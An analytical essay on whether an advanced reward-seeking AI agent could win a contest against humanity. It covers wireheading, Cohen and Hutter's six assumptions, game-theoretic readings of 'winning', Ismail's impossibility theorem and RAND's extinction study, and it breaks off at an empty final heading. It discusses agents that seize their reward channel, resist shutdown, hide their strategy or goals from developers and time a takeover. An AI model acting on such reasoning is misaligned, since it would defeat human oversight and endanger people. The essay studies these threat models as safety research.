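# Whether an advanced reward-seeking agent could win a contest against humanity

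## Why does the argument about reward-seeking agents need a contest?

Reinforcement learning is a way of building AI systems that learn from a score. The program, called an agent, takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward. It has to learn from experience which actions bring high rewards, and it then picks the actions that it predicts will bring the most reward over time. In an article for The Conversation, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients so as to cure as many as possible. In his example, the action is giving a treatment and the reward is a cured patient. Reinforcement learning agents have since beaten people at chess and Go, and developers also use rewards to tune chatbots that first learned to write by predicting text.

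Some theorists, including Cohen and Hutter, argue that a capable enough agent would take over the process that delivers its reward and then come into conflict with people. Their conclusion, human extinction, follows only if the agent wins. The argument therefore depends on the winning premise, the claim that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat humanity in such a conflict. This premise is easy to overlook because most of the published reasoning concerns why the agent would have a motive to fight.

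### Reward and wireheading

Reward always reaches an agent through a physical path, called the reward channel. For example, a sensor takes a reading or a person types in a rating, and a cable carries the result to a computer's memory. A reward-seeking agent chooses its actions to maximise the signal it expects to receive through this channel over time. It can do this by carrying out the task its designers meant to encourage, or by taking control of the channel and feeding itself high numbers, which researchers call wireheading.

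Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) traces the term "wireheading" to a 1954 paper by Olds and Milner, in which a rat could push a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. In 2011 Ring and Orseau gave a theoretical agent the equivalent, a "delusion box" through which the agent's own actions could raise the reward it observed, and showed that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this to drugs that act directly on pleasure, and adds a case specific to software, where an agent may have an incentive to alter the computer program that usually calculates its reward. Mild forms of wireheading already occur in language models, which inflated their own grades when the grades determined their reward in the experiments of *Does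 Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025).

A rat pressing a bar for reward is no danger to the laboratory, so explaining why a machine in the same position would be dangerous requires a further argument.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can never fully distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents. Their main example supposes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. This assumption removes the difficulty of measuring what people care about, so any remaining problem must have another source. The designers point a camera at the box, a text-recognition program reads the number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope that an agent that learns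 to raise the number will improve the world.

To choose well, the agent needs a hypothesis about what its reward depends on, and it has at least two to consider. Reward could equal the number on the box or the number that the camera sees. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the box is far from the agent's computation and the camera image is near it. Nothing has yet come between the box and the camera, so both models fit every past reward equally well. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only where they predict different things, so more data of this kind won't change the agent's odds.

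An agent with a long future gains by testing which of the two models is correct, because it would act very differently under each and the test takes little effort. The agent has a sheet of paper with a number on it placed in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1. The agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model but not the proximal one. No experiment could favor the distal model instead, because every reward passes through the camera. From then on, the agent acts to control what the camera records.

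One of the podcast's hosts asked whether designers could block this in advance by holding up sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that designers would need a signal, such as a button, to tell the agent this, and that a slightly longer proximal model would then fit all the data. In that model, reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He conceded that enough of these measures might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and said he would like to see people try.

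### The six assumptions

Box and camera are only an illustration. The general argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restated and defended in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about the workings of an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty will probably understand what learning costs and what it is worth, and will act rationally on that understanding.
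3. Such an agent will probably not start out with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. An experiment to tell those two hypotheses apart costs little, whichever of them the agent believes.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why some achievement is impossible, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably bring it about.
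6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal agent, meaning a player who does not always choose the best available action, in any game where winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 to 4 supply the motive, and Cohen identifies cases where they can fail. Assumption 3 probably does not hold for a program that has only seen chessboards, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis for it than one involving planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. He expects the assumption to hold for agents that do economically useful work in the world, because they need a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway. Assumption 4 can fail for an agent that looks only a short way ahead, since an experiment uses up a larger share of the time it cares about. Such an agent can still satisfy Assumption 2, because skipping the test is rational if it cares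 about only the next five rewards and thinks one model is a billion times likelier than the other.

The essay also describes a gap in the argument. An agent might stop seeing its rewards altogether and know that it has. It could then no longer test between the two models, so the argument for running a test would not apply. Cohen wrote that he could have stated the existence of a test separately from its cost, though he thinks Assumption 4 technically covers the case if an impossible experiment has infinite cost. An agent that knew it could not see its rewards would hedge by putting a 1 in front of the camera and protecting it, while also devoting substantial resources to raising the number on the box, which in the example means making the world good.

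Readers have mostly argued about Assumption 1. Alex Turner, in his post *Reward is not the optimization target*, and others after him hold that reward selects which behaviours survive training and need not become something the trained system pursues. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it must spend the early tries finding out what raises the score, and he sees no difference between that and deliberately pursuing reward. A reader of his essay countered with a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but still declines them. This seems a fair reply to the claim that understanding reward entails seeking it. But the disagreement is about whether training will produce reward-seeking agents, and the premise that such an agent could win matters once somebody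 has built one.

### How people become opponents

If such an agent existed and had settled on the proximal model, it would have reason to stop people from interfering, rather than do what the rat did and sit quietly with its paper in front of its camera. The podcast's hosts suggested that a clever agent could simply edit its own memory so that the reward always read as maximal. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off. An agent that counts rewards far into the future would lose nearly all of them if that happened the next day, so tampering is worthwhile only if the agent can also stop people from undoing it. The comparison with addiction also fails. A heroin addict's judgement suffers, but the agent's need not, as the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* points out in its summary of the research. The agent would go on planning as well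 as before, and its only concern would be keeping its sensors secure.

People are one of several threats to the camera. Cohen and Hutter also list asteroids and cosmic rays, and defending against any of these takes energy. The agent's demand for energy has no natural limit. Let V be the value of an unbroken run of maximal reward, and p the probability that something interrupts it. If an interrupted run counts for nothing, the agent's expected value is (1 − p)V. In Cohen's example, the agent can cut p from one in a million to one in ten million over the next million years, which adds 0.0000009V to its expected value. A person would hardly bother with such a small improvement, because people also care about the effort and energy it takes. The agent's objective contains no term for energy used, so any gain justifies using more, and a comet defence becomes worth building.

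People need the same energy to grow food, so Cohen and Hutter describe a competition for every usable joule on Earth, with the agent putting its share into a fortress around the camera. This argument depends on scarcity. Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity* reproduces remarks to Motherboard in which Cohen said that he would be extremely uncertain about the outcome if resources were infinite, but that finite resources make competition unavoidable. The conflict also requires a long planning horizon, but not hatred of people or any mistake in the rewards they give. An agent that discounts the future steeply has little use for a comet defence, and Cohen accepts that it should not behave in this way.

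### From motive to outcome

Nothing so far tells us who gets the energy. Assumptions 5 and 6 do that work, and they make separate claims.

Assumption 5 is about possibility. In this case, it means that some course of action open to the agent would probably give it lasting control of the reward channel and of the resources that protect it. One obscure sequence of actions among trillions would be enough. Assumption 6 is the winning premise in general form. It means that, if such a course of action exists, the agent would probably succeed against opponents who are trying to stop it, because those opponents make mistakes. A person could accept Assumption 5 but reject Assumption 6 if they thought that a route to control exists but that no agent would find and complete it while governments and engineers tried to prevent this. Assumption 6 also applies however far behind the agent starts.

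When writing for a general audience, Cohen and Hutter explicitly assume both that an agent can gain so much power and that advanced agents would beat people head to head. Later restatements are more compressed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that self-preservation together with reward tampering is the best strategy for maximising reward "if feasible", a condition that covers much of what the last two assumptions covered in 2022.

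The agent's chance of winning a contest also affects its motive to start one. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent which does anything alarming without taking over the world gets shut off, and that this would be a poor way to collect reward over the long term. For example, if honest work would bring the agent 80% of the maximum reward for as long as it runs, and a failed takeover would bring it nothing, then an attempt has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above 80%. The threshold drops if the agent expects its operators to replace it soon, since honest work is then worth less. A reward-seeking agent that expects to lose therefore has reason to keep doing its job. If the agent judges its chances correctly, whether it could win affects whether a contest begins at all.

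Catastrophe does not follow logically from the six assumptions alone, because none of them covers energy, a long planning horizon, or the fact that people starve without farms. One reader of Cohen's essay granted that advanced agents may interfere with their own reward, but could not see how the published conclusion followed without further assumptions. Cohen answered the reader's other points, mostly about Assumption 1, but not this one. Cohen and Hutter supply the missing steps in prose, and these are fairly easy to grant for an agent that plans over the long term.

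The premise that the agent would win is harder to grant, but Cohen doubts it least. His essay gives each assumption a probability of failing, deliberately set high to favour human survival. He gives a 15% chance that Assumption 5 fails for at least a tenth of the very advanced agents that incautious developers would run, and a 5% chance that Assumption 6 fails for at least one in a hundred of them. Much of this confidence comes from his definition of a "sufficiently advanced" AI as one capable of taking over the world if it wanted to.

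## What does "sufficiently advanced" mean, and does the definition settle the answer?

If an AI counts as sufficiently advanced only when it could take over the world, it is no surprise that a sufficiently advanced AI would win. Similarly, a "sufficiently fast" runner, defined as someone who can run a mile in three minutes, would break the world record of about 3 minutes 43 seconds, but the definition gives no reason to think anyone will ever run that fast.

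Cohen accepts most of this. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he describes Assumption 6 as effectively the claim that "dangerous AI" is a coherent concept. His definition of dangerous AI covers only agents for which all six assumptions hold, including Assumption 6. If a reader finds the concept coherent but expects that nobody will ever build such an agent, Cohen advises disputing his estimate of whether such agents will exist, rather than Assumption 6.

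### What Cohen's definition covers

Cohen sets a high bar for "sufficiently advanced". He thinks taking over the world looks hard because an AI would have to withstand attempts to shut it off once people noticed something was wrong. He reasons that an AI people could not destroy even with conventional weapons must have taken over their strategically important infrastructure. He does not claim merely human-level AI could do this, and he expects such AI to endanger humanity only by helping to create something more advanced. He also declines to comment on "merely Einstein-level agents". He grants for the sake of argument that human-level AI will arrive at least a year before dangerously advanced AI, and he sets no upper limit on the gap.

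If "sufficiently advanced" means able to take over the world, a failed takeover could not count against the premise. If an AI tried to seize its reward channel next year and engineers stopped it, Cohen could reply that it was not sufficiently advanced. The definition also settles Assumption 5 for a contest against humanity, since an AI able to take over the world can exist only if taking over the world is possible.

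Cohen's 5% credence that Assumption 6 fails for at least one in a hundred agents assumes that somebody has already built the agents. He supposes that at least ten people, companies or AIs run very advanced agents that plan over the long term, without trying to avoid his six assumptions. Some of these operators might believe that almost any design is safe, while others might fear a catastrophe but ignore his argument.

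Cohen gives a separate 3% chance that there will never be ten such developers, even where the law allows it. This 3% has to cover both the possibility that progress stops after human-level AI, so that dangerously advanced AI never arrives, and any doubt that a machine could have so much power. His 61% total for human survival includes the 3% but not the 5%. The rest of the total is 48% for people actively preventing deployment and 10% for the chance that every agent of this kind breaks at least one of the six assumptions. Cohen supports the 3% by noting how many people and how much money there are in the world. This is a good reason to expect many attempts, but it seems a weak reason to expect one of them to produce a machine that can overpower everyone else.

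Cohen seriously doubts that very advanced agents would have any difficulty outwitting people in "the game of controlling resources and infrastructure". If "very advanced" means very good at cognitive work, this part of his defence is a claim about the world that could be false, rather than something true by definition. The essay offers no further argument for it.

The definition also leaves out the agent's circumstances. Whether an AI can take over the world depends on which machines it can reach, who is watching it, and what other AI systems people have on their side. An agent could cross Cohen's threshold without learning anything new if its operators connected it to more equipment, and it could fall back below if its rivals improved. An agent that expects to lose also has reason to hold back, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to wait until it has a workable takeover plan. The premise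 that the agent would win is therefore more likely to hold for contests that agents choose to start than for a randomly chosen agent of the same ability, provided that waiting doesn't put the agent at a serious disadvantage and that it judges its chances well.

### Definitions that do not mention victory

Evidence could count against the premise only if capability is measured in a way that leaves the outcome of the contest open. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its article *Advanced agent properties* lists properties that might make an AI powerful enough to need new safety methods or to be decisive in large-scale events, but it offers no necessary and sufficient definition of an advanced agent.

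One example is the point at which an AI might resist its off-switch. It would need "big-picture strategic awareness", which includes knowing that it runs on a computer that people can turn off, and the ability to reason backwards from its goals to its actions across many fields. A companion page, Arbital's *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets the general threshold at the point where people need alignment theory to deal with a machine. Neither condition implies that the AI would win, since it could fully understand its off-switch and still have no way to stop anyone from pressing it.

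Other properties on Arbital's list include learning new fields, predicting human psychology, improving faster than people can react, and finding options that people would not have thought of. Only one entry mentions winning a conflict. It describes psychological or material abilities so far above the human level that they "could" let an AI win from a position of great material disadvantage. Arbital lists this property separately from strategic awareness and general intelligence, so an agent might have those without this one. However, Arbital also asserts that a general superintelligence would have every property on the list, including this one.

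Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* ranks ability within a single field. It defines "superhuman" as always winning, with computer chess in 2006 as its example. But an AI can be far above the human level in a complicated field and still have odd weaknesses, making some moves that human masters can see are wrong. An agent with a high average level of play may therefore still have a weakness that people can exploit.

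*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses a less demanding standard, which it calls advanced capability. A system meets this standard if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, bring significant power in today's world. The system need not be better at everything, and the definition does not specify how much power it would obtain.

The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the closest of these definitions to Cohen's. It proposes "strategically superhuman" as the threshold to watch, meaning better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. This includes predicting people and institutions, persuading them, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over years while adjusting plans as things change. An agent could qualify even if it were bad at solving a Rubik's Cube by hand, because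 it could pay or persuade a person to do that.

This definition includes the agent's situation. In the discussion below the essay, its author explained that an AI inside a perfectly sealed simulation would have no strategic power, and that an agent on a laptop would count only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. One reader objected that people become more capable by using AI systems, which raises the threshold, so an agent might never cross it however powerful AI becomes. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but did not place much hope in it, because an AI system could copy many of the tools that help people. Another reader expected strategic AI to have only a limited advantage at first, since people would be using a lot of other AI.

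A strategically superhuman agent, one better than the best group of humans, might still lose to several groups acting together, just as the strongest army in a war can lose to an alliance. Under this definition, the premise that the agent would win is therefore a prediction that could be false, and anyone defending it has to compare the agent's advantage with the combined strength of its opponents.

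### What "if winning is possible" could mean

Assumption 6 applies only where winning is possible, and Cohen's essay does not define "possible". It could mean that the agent has a policy (a plan for what to do in every situation) that beats every opponent. It could mean that some policy beats the opponent the agent faces. Or it could mean only that the agent might win by luck.

In some games, one side has a policy that beats every opponent. In Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite edges, the first player wins with best play. The proof does not reveal the winning moves, so a better player is still more likely to find them. Once the first player knows them, the opponent's skill is irrelevant. Checkers has no such policy, because it ends in a draw if both players play perfectly. Researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, describe an agent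 as "strongly solving" a game if it plays optimally whatever its opponent does, but even such an agent could not beat a perfect opponent at checkers.

Under this reading, Assumption 6 is easy to accept, because an advanced enough agent would probably find a forced win if one existed. But nobody has shown that a takeover is a forced win. If it were, human precautions would not affect the outcome, and Assumption 6 would not need to specify that the opponent is suboptimal.

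"Sufficiently advanced" could mean having a policy that beats the actual opponent. Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw with best play, but people still lose at it. Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe* cites Martin Gardner's description of a master player as someone who knows how novices usually respond and studies each opponent's style to predict their mistakes. Gardner noted that a machine may win more often by playing recklessly than by playing safely, because safe play tends to end in a draw. On this reading, a better player needs accurate knowledge of the opponent's mistakes and may have to take risks to exploit them.

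The game of matching pennies shows how much depends on the kind of mistake. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices. One player wins the round if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the opponent chooses heads with probability ½, and the agent, who is trying to match, chooses heads with probability q. The chance of a match is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

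The value of q cancels out, so no amount of intelligence lets the agent win more than half the rounds on average. Nobody can beat this opponent, even though it plays suboptimally. Against a person who always chose heads, it would win only half the rounds when it could have won all of them. The agent can gain an advantage only if the opponent is biased. If the opponent chooses heads 60% of the time, for example, an agent that notices can win 60% of the rounds by always choosing heads.

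In a single round of matching pennies, either player might win by luck, so winning is possible in the weakest sense. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the example of a lottery, where some policy chooses the winning ticket, but this doesn't mean you have the power to win with high probability. If "possible" includes winning by luck, Assumption 6 is false, since a better player has no better chance of picking the right ticket. The paper suggests measuring a limited agent's power by the best policy it knows about. By this measure, an agent becomes more powerful as it learns how its environment works.

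Assumption 5 requires only that some sequence of actions would work. An agent that cannot tell this sequence from the others is in the same position as a person buying a lottery ticket. To be likely to win, the agent must know enough to find the right sequence and carry it out while people respond.

There are also positions that the better player cannot win. In a chess ending with a king and rook against a lone king, the side with the rook can force checkmate, and a competent amateur knows how. A lone king can never give checkmate, so even the best chess program in the world could not win with one. It might draw if the amateur blundered, but otherwise it could only delay its loss. Assumption 6 does not cover this case, because it applies only when winning is possible.

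Yudkowsky (2016) offers a possible reply in *Superintelligent*. He agrees that a superintelligence could not beat a perfect tic-tac-toe player if the game consists only of marks on a grid. But in a real game that it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage the other player. The agent in the chess ending might also do something away from the board. This is a good reason not to assess an AI's prospects by the official rules of its task. But the larger game also has positions that one side cannot win, and the reply does not establish whether the agent is in one of them. Yudkowsky himself holds that superintelligences would be bounded and could not bring about every outcome that someone can describe. He adds that a bound can still be very high, just as a supernova is extremely hot but not infinitely so.

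The middle reading, in which some policy beats the actual opponent, is the most useful for analyzing the contest over the reward channel. Under this reading, the premise depends on whether people make mistakes that the agent can predict and whether the agent is in a position to exploit them. The general fact that people are imperfect does not establish either condition.

### Ismail's impossibility theorem

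In *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), Mehmet Ismail, a political economy researcher at King's College London, tried to prove that under certain conditions no machine could be superhuman. Ismail considers games between one person and one machine, including games in which both can gain. The players take turns and can see every earlier move. They play each game equally often in both roles, so neither benefits from going first. One player outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher, however many times they repeat the contest.

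By his definition, a superhuman machine outperforms the person in at least one game and is never outperformed in any game. Its strategy must also be no worse than average by the standards of human players. The last condition rules out a machine that stays ahead by making both sides do badly. Ismail then makes three further assumptions:

- **Freedom of the Mind:** nobody else controls or has access to the person's brain. In particular, the machine may not copy it digitally and use the copy to predict the person's choices.
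- **Access:** at any point in any game, the person can read and copy the machine's program, and can therefore take its strategy as given. The person may not alter the program.
- **Rationality:** the person chooses whichever strategy brings them the highest payoff against the machine's strategy.

The theorem is that no superhuman machine can exist if all three hold. To prove it, Ismail uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Stopping ends the game. Continuing makes the total payoff larger but gives the other player the chance to stop. With six decisions, the payoffs are:

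| Where the game ends | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| First player stops at decision 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player stops at decision 2 | 1 | 4 |
| First player stops at decision 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second player stops at decision 4 | 3 | 6 |
| First player stops at decision 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second player stops at decision 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 7 |

At decision 6, the second player gets 8 by stopping instead of 7 by continuing. Knowing this, the first player should stop at decision 5 and take 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier decision, so two players who both reason this way stop immediately and receive 2 and 1. In experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn more.

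The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a superhuman machine exists and that the three other assumptions hold.
2. If the machine works backwards from the end and stops at its first chance, it earns much less than people usually do. It then fails the requirement to be at least average.
3. Let m be the number of decisions. If the machine goes first and stops immediately with a probability above ¾, its expected payoff is below 2 × ¾ + (m + 2) × ¼, which is still below average in a long game. So it must continue with a probability of at least ¼.
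4. The person reads the machine's strategy and chooses the best response to it.
5. The machine cannot also be making the best response to the person. If both players were doing so, the game would end at decision 1, which the earlier steps have ruled out.
6. Ismail argues that the player who makes the best response must then earn more than the other. The person therefore outperforms the machine in both roles, so the machine is not superhuman after all.

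Ismail accepts that a superhuman machine may be possible if any one of the three assumptions fails. Without Access, a person has to guess the machine's strategy and may guess wrong. Without Rationality, the person may respond badly even to a strategy they know. Without Freedom of the Mind, the machine might predict the person's choice and respond to it.

The proof has problems. A minor one appears in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, Ismail's revision of November 2023, which replaces expert judgement with a measured average. A review of centipede experiments found that people stopped, on average, at least 40% of the way through games of this kind. From this Ismail derives a minimum average payoff of 0.8m − 0.5. But in the table, stopping at decision n gives the two players an average of n + 0.5, so the minimum should be 0.4m + 0.5. For six decisions, this is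 2.9 rather than Ismail's 4.3. Step 3 still works with the corrected minimum if the game has at least ten decisions.

Step 6 is a more serious problem, because a machine that chooses at random can get a higher expected payoff than a person who responds perfectly. Suppose the machine goes second. It stops at decision 2 with probability 0.6, and otherwise continues and stops at decision 4. A person who knows this can stop immediately and receive 2, or continue and stop at decision 3, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. Stopping at decision 3 is the person's best option, but it gives the machine an expected payoff of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6.

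When the machine goes first, it can continue at decision 1, stop at decision 3 with probability 0.6, and otherwise stop at decision 5. The person's best response is to continue at decision 2 and stop at decision 4, which earns the person 4.2 and the machine 3.6. Across both roles, the machine earns 7.2 and the person 6.4. In a longer game, the machine can start each of these plans two decisions later, which adds 2 to every payoff and leaves the gaps between the players' payoffs the same.

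The 2023 revision changes the formal definition so that a person outperforms the machine if any human strategy would put the person ahead. In the centipede game, a person who stops at the first chance in both roles finishes ahead, by 6 to 2 in total. But a person who satisfied Ismail's Rationality assumption would not play this way, because 6 is less than 6.4. The centipede game therefore does not show that a rational person with access to the machine's strategy would come out ahead, though some other game might.

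### Does the theorem apply to a contest for control?

Even if the proof were sound, the theorem would not show that people could keep control of the reward channel. Ismail connects his definition of "superhuman" to Assumption 6 and extends it to games without a clear winner. He requires that a superhuman machine never be outperformed in any game. A machine that did slightly worse than people in centipede games, but could beat them in any struggle over power stations and computer networks, would therefore be sufficiently advanced by Cohen's definition but not superhuman by Ismail's.

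A lower score in the centipede game is also different from a defeat. If the machine goes first and the person stops at decision 6, the machine receives 5 and the person 8. A reward-seeking agent seeks to increase its own total, so it would prefer this result to the 2 it would have earned by stopping immediately. The rules of the game also guarantee that both players receive their payoffs and that each gets a turn, whereas a contest for control is partly about whether the other side gets another turn. Ismail acknowledges that his two-player model does not cover several machines interacting with several people.

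The Access assumption is harder to satisfy than it appears. Ismail compares it to consulting a chess engine during a game. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why this is such a large advantage, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well as it did by making those moves themselves. Access therefore gives people the machine's skill in addition to their own. Most arguments about a takeover concern people without this access.

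People may also be able to read a program without knowing what it will do. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave in a particular way. The paper argues that a less intelligent agent cannot accurately predict every decision of a more intelligent one, though its statistical predictions may still be better than chance. People could run a copy of the machine and watch it. This would be easy in a centipede game, which has only a few possible situations. In the real world, the copy would need the original's observations and memory, and people would have to test it in many situations that had not happened yet.

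Cohen is sceptical of a related idea, a tool for reading an agent's plans from its internal computations. He considers a perfect version nearly as unlikely as a perfectly secure reward channel, because the agent would be searching for ways around both. The agent's incentives make Access even less plausible. Bengio and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of future reward tampering gives an agent a strong reason to deceive people. An agent waiting for a good opportunity would want to keep its strategy secret.

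In 2022 Ismail recommended making research on superhuman AI widely, if not publicly, accessible. In his revision, he recommends giving access only to selected policymakers and researchers. Wider access would let more people study the machine's strategy, but if it included working copies, more people could also run the machine carelessly.

Freedom of the Mind, which the revision calls Strategic Unpredictability, is a weaker protection than its name suggests. It prevents the machine from predicting a person perfectly, but the machine may not need perfect predictions. In matching pennies, a player who knows that the opponent chooses heads 60% of the time can win more often than not. Ismail proposes strict regulation of digital copies of the brain and, in the revision, control over access to certain human data. These measures could make people harder to predict, but an agent could still learn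 the habits of people and institutions by watching them.

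## What would the agent have to achieve to win?

An agent that can predict people's mistakes still has to turn them into a victory, and how hard that is depends on what counts as winning. Four outcomes could count, listed here from easiest to hardest:

1. The agent seizes the reward channel briefly, for example by overwriting its score before anyone reacts.
2. It holds the channel while people try to take it back.
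3. It removes humanity's ability to interfere, which amounts to a takeover.
4. It kills everyone.

Public estimates of the danger often mix up different outcomes. People in the field quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the figure at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They clearly disagree, but we can't tell by how much unless we know whether they mean the same outcome.

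The reward argument depends on the agent taking over, because people would not let it take the energy they need to live while they could still stop it. Once they could no longer stop it, they would go extinct even if the agent never aimed at that. *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), a summary of a talk, likewise holds that complete control over reward requires blocking human control.

A reward-seeking agent would need people until machines could supply its computers with electricity and spare parts. If everyone died before then, the agent would soon lose its reward.

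### Holding the channel

Suppose an agent has seized its reward channel and has a 1% chance of losing it in any given year. The chance that it still holds the channel after 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it reduces the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance rises to about 90%, but the chance of holding the channel for 1,000 years is only about 37%. With any constant risk, however small, the agent will almost certainly lose the channel eventually.

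This is a problem for an agent that plans without a time limit. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to keep raising the probability that its camera sees a 1 "forevermore". To have a good chance of seeing a 1 forever, the agent would have to keep reducing its yearly risk of losing the channel. If that risk started at 1% and halved every year, the yearly risks would add up to only 2%, and the agent would have about a 98% chance of never losing the channel. It is hard to see how an agent could do this while people remained free to keep trying new ways to stop it. A very far-sighted agent that sets out to hold its channel therefore has a reason to go on to take over.

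Switching off the original machine also might not end the contest. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen describes an agent that first launches a helper program to secure its reward channel. The helper would keep defending the channel even if the computer at the end of it had no power.

An agent that discounts the future needs much less. Let γ be its discount factor, so that a reward next year is worth γ times the same reward today, and let h be the yearly risk of losing the channel. Compared with an agent that could never lose the channel, it can expect this share of the total discounted reward:

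(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − h))

| Discount factor γ | Share with a 1% yearly risk | Share with a 0.1% yearly risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 9% | 50% |

With a 1% yearly risk, the agent in the top row already expects 92% of the most it could get, so it would not attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of losing everything. The agent in the bottom row expects only 9%, so it would accept a large chance of failure in exchange for permanent safety.

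The way developers train an agent may also limit how far ahead it looks. They usually divide training into episodes, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines as sets of actions that share a reward. An agent that cares only about the current episode can win outright by seizing control briefly, as long as nobody reverses this before the reward arrives. It probably has no time to disempower anyone if the episode is one small programming task, but a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward if the agent treats its whole working life as one episode. Several agents with short episodes might also work together, which Redwood Research considers a serious concern.

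Developers could use this difference to detect some reward-seeking agents. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training inside an isolated container. An agent that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if its developers then decide not to release it. An agent with longer plans has a reason to decline the offer and wait. The test might fail with either agent, because the AI may not believe the offer.

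Nobody knows whether training will produce agents that care only about reward in the current episode or agents that also care about reward in other episodes. For near-future AIs that seek reward for its own sake, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* gives 55% credence to the first kind and 45% to the second, including 25% for agents that would hide their wider goals during training to keep developers from changing them. These are tentative guesses, but they leave a good chance that a reward-seeking agent would be satisfied with much less than a takeover.

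### Is extinction the right test?

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the think tank RAND, published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone, the hardest outcome to achieve. They did not consider whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. If a catastrophe killed 9,999 out of every 10,000 people, more than 800,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

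The team examined three scenarios: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors. They judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but they could not rule out extinction from deliberate and far greater warming.

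The team concluded that in all three scenarios, an AI would fail unless it adopted human extinction as an objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept operating after society collapsed. They considered extinction immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible, and thought that someone might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

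Critics reply that the decisive event is the loss of control, which could come long before extinction and require far fewer deaths. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country to gain control of it. In May 1940, German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day or so. An AI that gained control of the whole world in a similar way could take as long as it liked over what it did next. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) treats an "irreversible loss of human control" as an extreme risk in its own right.

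A reward-seeking agent does not seem to need to aim for human extinction, because taking the energy people live on would have the same result. It could also delay becoming self-sufficient if people kept running the power stations it controlled. It would still need control of important physical systems, and probably secrecy and human help at first. RAND's finding that causing human extinction would be very hard therefore does not settle how hard a takeover would be.

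The Dutch surrender also shows why the loss of control has to be irreversible. The Dutch government carried on from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. An AI that had taken over the whole world would face no outside army, but if it depended on millions of unwilling workers, it would risk losing control every year.

### What if the agent might lose?

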